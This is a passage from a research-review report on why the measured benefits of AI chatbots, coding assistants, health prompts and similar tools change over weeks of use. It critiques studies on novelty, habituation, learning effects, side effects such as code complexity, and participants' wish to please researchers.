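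Emotional conversations also began 2.6 points ahead on engagingness but lost 0.22 points of that lead per session. If the decline were linear, the lead would disappear around the thirteenth conversation and become a deficit of about 1.6 points by the twentieth. A one-session trial would have found emotional topics more engaging, but the average over the whole month showed no reliable difference.

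Individuals varied widely around these averages. Across all versions, 59% of participants came to like their chatbot more over the month, counting any upward trend, however slight. People preferred moderately warm chatbots to the warmest version. Developers commonly train models on ratings given after a single conversation, and Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overestimate how much people will approve of warmth in the long run.

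### Attachment grew as the appeal faded

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This "separation distress" rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster among people with warmer chatbots. Over the same month, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues relate this to the distinction in addiction research between liking and wanting. They classified 23% of participants as liking their chatbot less while feeling sadder to part from it. They would expect one more person to follow that pattern for every 23 people who received a warm chatbot rather than a cold one.

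The growth in distress calls for more caution than the engagingness ratings. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, whereas on earlier Fridays they knew they would be back on Monday. Some of the increase may therefore be a reaction to the end of the study rather than a sign of attachment building over the month. The average 6-point difference between warm and cold chatbots is safer evidence because both groups faced the same ending.

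Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people took part in a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered a survey about a month later. Talking to a warm chatbot rather than a cold one made no detectable difference to whether these people expected to seek AI companionship in future (1.3 points), whereas the difference after a month of conversations was 5.8 points. Results for the belief that AI is really conscious were similar, at 0.9 points after one session and 4.9 after a month of conversations.

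Researchers who tested only one conversation would thus have overstated the lasting appeal of warm chatbots and missed their effect on demand for AI companionship. Reducing all the results of a short trial by the same percentage would not correct both errors.

The team did not assign people to the two trials at random, which weakens the comparison between them. The one-session group also answered a month after its conversation, while the other group answered immediately after its last, so the larger effects could partly reflect how recently people had used the chatbot.

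One further measure avoids the problem of timing because participants in both trials completed it just after talking to the chatbot. At the end of each trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. After a month, 44% stayed to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. However, the two trials recruited participants separately, and some people may have been saying goodbye to a month-long routine as much as to the chatbot.

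### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the same length, but its design is much less informative about habituation. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

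Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and hardly changed over the four weeks, but the team had told participants to talk for at least five minutes. Time spent can be used to detect habituation only when people are free to stop, and participants who were bored by the second week would still have had a reason to meet the minimum.

The team first measured dependence and compulsive use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. Any change during that week, when a habituating response would fall fastest, became part of the baseline. Kirk and colleagues instead collected ratings from the first conversation onwards, so they saw both the early lead and its decline.

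Random assignment did allow a comparison of text with voice, and voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot. But Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for time spent, and voice affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, against 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one. Adjusting for time meant comparing people who spent equal time, such as an unusually keen text user and a typical voice user who each spent six minutes a day. This gave up some of the balance that random assignment had created.

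Voice was also newer to the participants. About 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, whereas nearly half used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Part of voice's apparent advantage could therefore be due to novelty, and the advantage might have been smaller after several months.

The trial could not show whether using a chatbot makes people more or less lonely, because every group used one. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused this. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. Since they chose how long to talk, loneliness may just as easily have caused heavy use as resulted from it.

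### Exercise videos that kept their advantage

An intervention's benefit doesn't always shrink as people's response to it weakens. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, the fitness study described earlier in this report, participants watched short videos that showed their own face on a fitter person's body. They then held a wall-sit (sitting against a wall without a chair) and did crunches, each for as long as they could. The control group did the same exercises without the videos.

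In the fourth week, the video group's gain over its first-day performance was 31 percentage points larger than the control group's for wall-sits and 28 points larger for crunches. Both differences were about 13 points larger than in the first week. Chance could explain that increase, but there was no sign of the video group's advantage wearing off.

The videos lost some of their appeal. Interest and enjoyment peaked around days 5 to 7, then fell towards the control group's level. The video group's improvement slowed from about the second week, and by the fourth the two groups were improving at roughly the same rate. The researchers had made only four videos for each person, and one participant blamed a loss of interest on how repetitive they were.

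The researchers suggest that performance held up after interest faded because people had adopted the fitter self in the video as a personal standard, which no longer depended on excitement about the video. A simpler possibility is that people gained strength in the first two weeks and kept it by continuing to exercise. A trial could therefore find a stable advantage in performance even if the videos had stopped having any effect.

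The study is too small to settle the matter. Of its 31 participants, only 15 remained at the end, and 18 had already taken part in a one-week study with the same exercises. Control participants who stayed had begun with more interest in exercise than those who left. That should have favored the control group, so it probably doesn't explain the video group's lead.

### Phone prompts that stop working

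A prompt to go for a walk has to work again each time it is sent, so habituation should reduce its effect more directly. HeartSteps, a phone app for inactive adults, provides some of the best evidence. It could send up to five suggestions a day for 42 days, each one either to take a short walk or to stand up and move for a minute or two. A wristband counted each person's steps.

The team tested the prompts in a micro-randomised trial, which repeatedly randomises whether each person receives a treatment. At each of the five daily times, a participant had a 30% chance of receiving a walking suggestion, a 30% chance of a suggestion to move and a 40% chance of no message. The 37 participants provided 7,770 occasions for comparing steps with and without a prompt. Bad weather or a busy week should affect steps whether or not a prompt was sent, so researchers can track the prompts' effect from day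 to day without mistaking a general fall in activity for habituation.

At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps over the next half hour, an increase of 66%. Averaged over the six weeks, the gain was only 35 steps, or 14%, which could plausibly be due to chance. Walking suggestions added more steps, 271 at the start and 59 on average, but Seewald, Smith and colleagues (2018) report in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* that their effect was no longer detectable by day 29. With only 37 participants, the study could not rule out a small remaining effect.

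Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalysed the step counts minute by minute. Both kinds of suggestion worked mainly in the first quarter of the study, up to about day 10. Suggestions to stand up and move had the larger effect at first, but it faded much faster. The original analysis had found no detectable average effect of these suggestions. The two analyses measured steps differently, but together they suggest that a six-week average can hide an effect that lasted about ten days.

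The designers had tried to prevent this by tailoring each message to the person's location, the weather, the time and the day of the week. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), they also aimed for people to see about two suggestions a day, to limit burden and habituation. Perhaps people noticed that the messages kept making the same request even when the details changed. Yu and Qian recommend more variety in the content.

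Habituation is the most likely explanation for the decline, but the measured effect of prompts can also shrink because the prompts worked. If people get into the habit of walking at lunchtime, they will do so whether or not a prompt arrives, and the difference between occasions with and without a prompt will disappear. Researchers could check for this by looking at step counts on occasions without a prompt, which should rise if people have formed a habit and stay flat if they have started to ignore the prompts.

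*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with 93 students, similarly reports that the messages may have increased participants' steps, but that the effect decreased with time.

*Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the HeartSteps team has since redesigned the app. In the second version, a learning algorithm chose when to send walking suggestions to increase people's steps over the next half hour. The third version, still in development, will pair each suggestion with something pleasant, because newer research indicates that lasting exercise habits depend more on how people feel about exercise than on short bursts of it. The change could also help explain why responses to the old messages weakened. If people who had stopped responding to those messages began responding to the new ones,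 general fatigue could not have been the reason.

### Security warnings

Warnings are especially vulnerable to habituation because most turn out not to matter to the person who sees them. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes an experiment that used brain scans to measure people's responses to repeated security warnings. The response weakened by the second showing and kept falling linearly with further repetitions. It fell more for security warnings than for ordinary software.

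The scans measured attention in the brain, not behavior at people's own computers, so they don't show how many more people would ignore a warning after a month. Ebert et al. also cite a study in which 53% of participants clicked through security warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords. That figure comes from a single test and cannot show that repetition was the cause. Some participants may never have understood the warning, or may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe.

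Changing a warning's appearance each time helps restore attention. But habituation can also spread between systems, so people who have learned to dismiss warnings in one program dismiss similar ones elsewhere. If an AI tutor's reminder to check its answers looks like the disclaimer on every other chatbot, pupils may ignore it from the first day, and it would have little effect even in a short trial. A reminder with an unusual design would probably do well in a short trial, but its advantage could shrink as pupils got used to it. Replacing the design every few weeks might help for a while, but Thompson and Spencer's list suggests a limit, because a stimulus that revives an old response revives it less with each repetition.

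## Learning and side effects: other reasons a measured benefit changes

Suppose the algebra tutor's advantage shrinks from 4 points to 1 over a school year. Fading novelty would produce that pattern, but so would teaching shortcuts that work on the autumn's simple equations and fail on the spring's harder ones. The school could fix lessons that teach shortcuts, but if novelty has faded it can only accept the smaller benefit. A growing advantage is just as ambiguous, because pupils may be learning to ask better questions, or the developer may have released a better model halfway through the year.

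Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap over time alone. They also need to know how people's use of the tool changed and what happened to the work they did with it.

### Learning to use the tool

A short trial may end while people are still learning to use a tool. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) studied how long people take to become familiar with one. Twelve computer science researchers each used a writing tool ten times over three weeks. The tool, built on the now outdated GPT-4, helped them write the opening tweet of a thread explaining a technical topic to the public. It took them through seven steps, from an everyday example to a finished draft, and they could edit the instructions it sent to the model.

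In interviews, 11 of the 12 participants said they had come to understand the tool fully, after an average of 4.27 sessions, or nearly an hour and a half of use. The average rating of its usefulness rose from 5.47 out of 7 before that point to 6.32 after it. Ratings of the seven steps stayed about the same throughout. Most of the improvement seems to have come from editing the instructions, which people found more useful once they had worked out how to adapt the tool to their own topics.

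Long and colleagues conclude that there was no novelty effect, but their figures are consistent with one. Usefulness averaged 5.82 in the first session, compared with 5.47 for the whole period before familiarisation, so ratings may have dipped before they rose. The twelfth participant, a theorist whose topics had few everyday examples, never mastered the tool, and all ten of their sessions count towards the "before" average. Measured from the first session, the gain is 0.5 points rather than 0.85. Participants also judged their own tweets, and there was no control group, so they may have become more comfortable with the tool without writing any better.

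*It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer dip. The team recruited 12 usability evaluators, who watch recordings of people using a product and note where they struggle. In each of five sessions over three weeks, the evaluators analysed one video alone and two with AI assistants. The better of the two assistants had caught 76% of the problems that the researchers found by hand, and the weaker one 54%. Nobody told the evaluators how the assistants differed.

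Ratings of trust and efficiency started high, fell in the second session and recovered from the third onward. The evaluators ignored 8% of the assistants' suggestions in the first session and 16% in the second. Kuang and colleagues attribute the high early ratings to novelty, but boredom doesn't seem to have caused the fall. One evaluator recalled being very impressed at first and becoming more critical after noticing mistakes. Learning about a tool can therefore lower ratings before it raises them, because people discover its faults before they know how to work around them.

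In the first session, evaluators also rated the two assistants as almost equally expert. The weaker one's rating fell behind only from the second session onward. A single-session study would have suggested that an assistant's quality makes no difference to how people see it.

Evaluators also found quicker ways to work. At first, many watched a video twice, often once for an overview and again to write up the problems. By the fourth session nobody did, even without an assistant, so part of the time saved came from practice at the task rather than practice with AI. From the third session, many evaluators with an assistant let the video run while they accepted or edited suggestions. One said they no longer double-checked the better assistant, although it still missed about a quarter of the problems. The share of problems that evaluators together covered showed no trend over the sessions, so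 the quicker method did no obvious harm, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a small decline.

### When ratings rise in every group

Repeated use can improve people's opinion of a chatbot even if the chatbot learns nothing about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The team randomly assigned each person to a model with no personal information, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one with a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire.

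Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot. But closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, and perceived competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14. Each measure rose by a little over half a point from the first session to the last. Researchers running a trial with only the memory group might have attributed the whole rise to the chatbot's growing knowledge of its users.

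The model without personal information started afresh every day, so it could not have become better at advising a particular person. People may have learned what to ask or felt more at ease. The topic also changed daily, and some topics may suit a chatbot better than others. The analysis covers only the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. Dropout alone can't have caused the rise, because the same people gave ratings every day, but those who left might have come to like the chatbot less.

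Five days is also too short to show whether such a rise lasts. People in the four-week trial described earlier tired of warm chatbots. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different chatbots, topics and questions.

One difference between the groups in Akbulut and colleagues' trial did change with time. After the first session, people with either personalised model were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. For the questionnaire group, the gap began at 0.39 points and shrank by about 0.05 points per session, leaving roughly half of it by the fifth. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon can feel presumptuous. However, the memory group showed a similar gap on the first day, when its model had nothing to remember. Both personalised models had instructions to tailor their replies, and those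 instructions may have put people off. A one-day trial would have exaggerated this drawback of the questionnaire-based model.

### Does the benefit grow with practice?

Studies of a few weeks can't show whether people keep improving for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging it.) By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

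Some of this rise occurred across all developers at once and may have had causes other than AI. To isolate the effect of each person's AI use, the team compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and it was higher for developers who had accumulated more AI-written code. At the level of use in April 2026, the two effects together raised output by 46%.

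He and colleagues suggest that short studies capture only the initial 12% and miss the later gain. Their month-by-month results fit that account less well, because most of the average gain arrived early. Three months after adoption, developers' average output was 1.32 times what it would otherwise have been. It was 1.27 times after six months and 1.41 times after nine. The amount of use mattered more than the time since adoption. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much from the first month to the ninth, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing.

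The statistical model partly explains this mismatch. It uses a logarithmic scale for accumulated AI-written lines, so each tenfold increase adds the same percentage to output. Its coefficients imply that nearly two thirds of the gain from accumulated use comes from the first thousand lines, which a heavy user could reach within weeks. The gain can therefore look almost flat when plotted against months, even though it grows with use.

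Heavy users may have gained more because high output led to heavy use, rather than because of practice, since developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines. The team therefore treats the link as an association. Nobody randomised who adopted AI or how much they used it. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and chance could plausibly explain either figure. The team argues that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

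These results are fairly good evidence that a benefit can last nine months, by which time the excitement of a new tool has probably faded. They are weaker evidence that skill made the benefit grow. The company could have tested that by randomly assigning developers different start dates and comparing experienced users with newcomers in the same month, when both had the same models.

### Fast work that slows later work

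A benefit can also shrink because the tool creates problems that take time to appear. Hao He, who led the study of the company, also led the earlier *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which examined what happened when open-source projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. The researchers found 806 projects containing a Cursor settings file, used the file's date as the adoption date, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones without such a file.

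In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison predicted. The gain had disappeared after two months, but code complexity, a measure of how hard a project's code is to follow, was 41.6% higher on average after adoption and stayed high. Automated checks also produced 30% more warnings about possible faults.

A graph of the added lines would look just like a novelty effect. The alternative is that the early burst of work slowed what came after it, because developers had to fit each new feature into a larger and more tangled body of code. The team tested this by checking whether a rise in complexity predicted fewer added lines in the next month. It did. According to the model, doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, but its coefficient of −0.718 implies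 39%, because 2 to the power of −0.718 is 0.61.)

By the same calculation, a 41.6% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%. In this model, adopting Cursor multiplies output by about 2.8, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. He et al. consider so large an increase unlikely, and conclude that accumulated complexity contributed to the slowdown but does not fully account for it.

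They consider a cycle of excitement, frustration and abandonment "highly plausible" as a further cause. Developers may have first tried Cursor on jobs it did well, such as building quick prototypes, then run into its limits on harder ones and used it less. In months when developers were still changing their Cursor settings, projects continued to add more code than expected, which suggests that part of the gain disappeared because other projects had stopped using the tool. However, changing the settings is work on a project, so this comparison leaves out every month when a project was idle. That alone would make the remaining months look more productive.

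Even if developers did abandon Cursor, novelty would explain only part of the cycle. Someone who stops because the tool fails on difficult code has learned something about it and might return to a version that handles such code, while someone who was only curious might not. Records of how often each developer used Cursor, and for which tasks, could help separate the two cases, but the settings files show only that somebody in the project had tried it.

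### What a matched comparison can establish

Projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so adopters may have differed from other projects from the start. To reduce this problem, the team estimated each project's chance of adopting from its age and past activity, including monthly changes over the previous six months. It then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar chance and used the same main programming language. This should prevent the team from comparing a fast-growing project with a dying one.

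They then compared changes rather than levels. If complexity rose by 50% in adopting projects and by 10% in the matched ones, they would attribute the difference to Cursor. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, which makes that assumption more believable but can't prove it.

Matching also can't account for plans that don't appear in the records. Suppose a team decides to build a new version of its software in August and installs Cursor for the job. The number of added lines would jump in August and fall back by October even if Cursor made no difference, and the project's activity in July wouldn't predict the jump. Randomisation would spread such plans evenly across both groups.

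The same worry applies, less strongly, to complexity. A burst of building leaves a larger codebase, which is more complex in total. Cursor still raised complexity by about 9% after adjustment for codebase size and recent activity. This is better evidence than the unadjusted 41.6% increase that the AI-written code was itself harder to follow, because the 41.6% mostly reflects the larger amount of code.

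The overall pattern persisted, though more weakly, when the team counted only months in which a project was active, so dying projects don't explain the decline. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effects look smaller than they were. The study therefore gives good reason to think that a short burst of output and a lasting rise in complexity often follow adoption, but less reason to think that the rise in complexity ended the burst.

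### Costs that users overlook

Participants' own reports may miss side effects that appear later. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers who used JetBrains programming software, half of whom used its AI features. The AI users wrote substantially more code but deleted much more, and they switched more often between activities. In a separate survey, 62 developers reported that AI had made them more productive but had changed little else about how they worked. The logs and the survey covered different people, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a trial that relied on a questionnaire might have recorded the extra output and missed the extra deletion.

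Asking about more than productivity can reveal side effects. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second survey, the engineers still said AI made them more productive, but their experience of the work had worsened, especially in how well they could concentrate without interruption and how much mental effort the work took. If that strain leads people to make mistakes or stop using the tool, it could later reduce the benefit. However, everyone in the survey used AI, so changes in their jobs could also have caused the decline.

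Sometimes the burden falls on other people. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure would miss working code that will be hard to maintain.

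Randomising individual developers would not expose a side effect of this kind. Colleagues in the control group would have to review some of the extra code, leaving them less time for their own. The gap between the groups would then widen partly because AI had slowed the control group down. Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI would avoid much of this distortion if each team reviewed its own code.

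### Did inexperience explain METR's slowdown?

Inexperience with a tool can make it look harmful, not just less useful. This is central to the dispute over a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. Developers who used AI mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although developers estimated afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

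Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but there was little evidence that learning it explained the slowdown. Developers who already knew Cursor were slowed by a similar amount, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The slowdown also didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. METR had trained the developers at the start, and 93% of them had previously used chatbots or similar tools.

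The results beyond 50 hours of Cursor use can't show what experienced users gain, because they depend too heavily on one person. AI initially appeared to cut task time by about 25% in this range, which would fit a tool that takes a long time to master, but that figure came from a single developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks moved the estimate to roughly zero.

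The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that a few hours of practice would not have removed the slowdown, but it can't rule out that skills developed over months would have. There may also have been a novelty effect in the opposite direction from usual, since several developers said that taking part sometimes led them to use AI where it did not help. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that this slowed them down is mixed.

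The kind of work is another possible explanation. The projects in METR's trial were about ten years old on average and contained more than a million lines of code, and AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Developers who know an old project thoroughly may have less to gain from AI tools, even after they have mastered the tools.

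The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025 and is not an estimate of the effect of current tools. Becker and colleagues warned that better models, or better ways of using existing ones, could speed up work in the same setting. When METR tried to repeat the measurement in late 2025, many developers were no longer willing to work without AI.

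## Expectation and demand: participants who know what the trial hopes to find

The developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time, when it had slowed them down. They had little reason to flatter METR, so they probably believed what they said. In other trials, participants may praise a system only to be polite to the person who built it, and such praise, unlike a sincere belief, is unlikely to outlast the study.

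### Pleasing, believing and being watched

Suppose pupils in the school's trial give the algebra tutor 8 out of 10. Some know that the head teacher chose it and want the trial to go well. Some expect AI to improve their algebra, and that expectation makes them feel more confident. Others are working harder because somebody is recording their homework, and they credit the tutor with the improvement. A different change to the trial would lower the rating in each group.

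| What raises the rating | What would weaken it | Does it continue in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to please the researcher | Not knowing which result the researcher wants | No |
| Believing that AI helps | Losing faith in the tutor | Yes, for as long as the belief lasts |
| Being observed | Less recording, or less visible recording | Only if somebody keeps watching |

The psychologist Martin Orne noticed that volunteers would carry out boring and unpleasant tasks simply because an experimenter asked, and reasoned that they wanted to be "good subjects" and help science. In 1962 he set out which features of a study can act as demand characteristics. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, report that these ranged from campus rumours and the recruitment notice to the procedure itself. If researchers give the same test before and after a treatment,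 Orne wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". Pupils who answer the same questions about their confidence in algebra before and after using a tutor for two weeks will likewise realise that their answers are expected to change.

Some participants guess the wrong hypothesis, and others guess the right one and resist it. Those who go along with the hypothesis are not necessarily lying. Corneille and Lush argue that cues can produce genuine experiences, so a pupil who senses that the tutor should make algebra less frightening may really feel less frightened. In such cases, the wish to please the researcher is hard to separate from belief in the tutor.

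The effect of being observed is just as hard to separate from demand. The households described earlier, which used less electricity after postcards told them they were in a study, knew that someone was watching, but they could also guess that the researchers would welcome lower consumption. The same problem arises in laboratory experiments with the dictator game, in which a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, compared five such experiments. Four varied the giver's anonymity, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average. But participants may take elaborate steps to keep their choices secret as a sign that the researcher expects selfishness, so demand could account for some of the 21%.

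### Preferring the interviewer's phone

In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured politeness towards a developer by asking 200 men in Bangalore to compare the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer introduced herself as a computer scientist working on video players, pointed to one phone and said that it used "my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Her phone was chosen by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56 saw no difference.

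Half of the men were students at an elite scientific institute and half drove auto-rickshaws. The ratio was largest, at 35 to 7, when a foreign interviewer questioned drivers through a translator, and was 19 to 9 when a local interviewer questioned them alone. Chance could explain this difference. The script also called the player "new", and people tend to prefer things labelled new, so the overall ratio of 2.5 to 1 probably reflects both politeness and a taste for novelty.

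A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The team cut one video from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90 and halved its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video as her own, only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer claimed the worse video, 27 of 50 preferred it and 19 preferred the better one. When the local interviewer claimed it, 18 preferred it and 29 preferred the better one. Even among students, 10 of 50 preferred the worse video when the interviewer claimed it, up from 1 of 50.

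Calling the player new did not sharpen its blurred picture, so most of these men were probably being polite, though some may have trusted an expert's judgment over their own eyes. The interviewer's status may also have affected their answers, as may the number of people waiting for a reply, since the foreign interviewer always brought the translator when speaking to drivers. An AI developer who visits a school to ask pupils about an AI tutor has much the same advantages in status and expertise.

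Demand remains when a study moves online, even though there is no interviewer. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2024) reports two experiments on this. In one, participants who were led to believe that they were evaluating a keyboard based on research typed better and rated the experience more highly. This counts against the common assumption that demand distorts only what people say. The experiment doesn't show whether they typed better because they trusted the keyboard or because they had worked out which result the researchers wanted.

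One thought experiment concerned a virtual-reality illusion in which users come to feel that a virtual body is their own. Participants were given a description of the study that hinted at its hypothesis, and their answers fitted the hypothesis even though they hadn't experienced the illusion. If a description is enough to produce the expected answers, the same answers in the real experiment are poor evidence that anyone felt the illusion. The same doubt applies when participants in a trial report that a chatbot made them feel understood.

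### What happens when people only think an AI is helping

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested the effect of believing in an AI that did not exist. They recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words, and analysed data from the 255 who understood the instructions and completed the task properly. One group expected no help. They told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would read their stress through a webcam and adjust the difficulty. In reality, everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

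The group with the supposed mistake-based system had higher expectations of their own performance than the control group, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story made no clear difference to either rating. Neither story improved the results, with the control group solving 70.6% of the puzzles, the mistake-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%. Chance could easily produce these differences. Participants could have noticed that mistakes did not lead to easier puzzles, yet they agreed more than the control group that the difficulty had adapted well.

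In a second experiment, the team recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in random order. They expected to solve about three more with the AI, but solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it. Using the system lowered people's opinion of their performance by about the same amount in both conditions, so they still thought they did better with the sham AI.

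Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected more from the sham tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.28. Belief may have helped them, but the team could randomise only which story people heard, not how strongly they believed it. The correlation could also have come from the five practice puzzles everyone solved before each block, since people who found those easy might reasonably have expected a good score and then achieved it.

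In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to make people expect harm from an AI. They fitted 66 volunteers with electrodes and told them that the AI would adapt the pace of a task to their stress. Some read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. Others read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. A letter then flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters they had seen. They did this 200 times with the AI supposedly active and 200 times with it supposedly inactive.

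People expected to do better with the AI even after reading the negative description. Whichever description they had read, they did slightly better with the sham active, averaging 604 milliseconds per response and 90.07% correct, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.35% when it was inactive. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model that separates how quickly people gather evidence from how much evidence they need before answering. With the sham active, people seemed to gather evidence faster and to be slightly more cautious.

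Those 7 milliseconds are weak evidence that belief in the AI affected people's speed. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment. Only 27 of the 64 participants in the final sample said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI. If belief caused the sham's effect, it should have been larger among those 27, but it was not. The difference could also be due to chance. The team reports an effect size of 0.12, which is the average difference relative to how much that difference varied from person to person. With the 58 people in this analysis, chance would produce an effect at least that large about a third of the time. The team's model makes the effect look much more certain because it uses more than 22,000 separate responses and assumes that the sham changed everyone's speed by the same amount.

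Some people may also have expected good results because they had not taken in the negative description. In an online follow-up, all 90 people read it, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, though they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

Believing that an AI made something can also lower people's ratings of it. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Ragot and others in which people liked AI-generated art less when it was labeled as AI-made. Participants who think stories or sympathy should come from humans could therefore underrate an AI that offers them in a trial.

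### Do the sham experiments disagree?

The "AI washing" experiment seems to contradict both of these. Von Felten and colleagues asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, which they described in three ways: as a plain mouse, as one whose movements a predictive AI would smooth, and as one that an AI would adjust using readings from a sensor under the other hand. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for each AI version. Performance, workload and usability showed no reliable change, and nobody suspected a trick even when the interviewer asked about deception.

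The performance results are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest.

| Experiment | People analysed | Without the sham | With the sham | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 60.8% solved | 61.2% solved | 0.7% |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | 611 ms | 604 ms | 1.1% |
| Von Felten and colleagues, predictive AI | 28 | 5.54 bits per second | 5.57 bits per second | 0.5% |
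| Von Felten and colleagues, sensor AI | 28 | 5.54 bits per second | 5.60 bits per second | 1.1% |

Bits per second is a standard measure that combines the speed and accuracy of pointing. All four comparisons favour the sham by around 1%, and chance could plausibly explain each. Kloft and colleagues reported an effect and the others did not mainly because the teams analysed their data differently. With 28 people, von Felten and colleagues could reliably detect only a medium-sized effect, so they could not have ruled out a 1% improvement.

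The studies disagree about ratings largely because they asked different questions. None of the three teams found that the sham changed workload, which all measured with the same standard questionnaire. Kosch and colleagues found the lasting advantage when they asked participants how well they thought they had done, a question that closely matched one asked before the task. People who have just predicted that they will do better with AI have a reason to report that they did. Von Felten and colleagues asked for a prediction but did not repeat the question afterwards. In interviews, though, their participants often described the AI mouse as smoother or faster, so the belief had persisted even though the questionnaires did not detect it.

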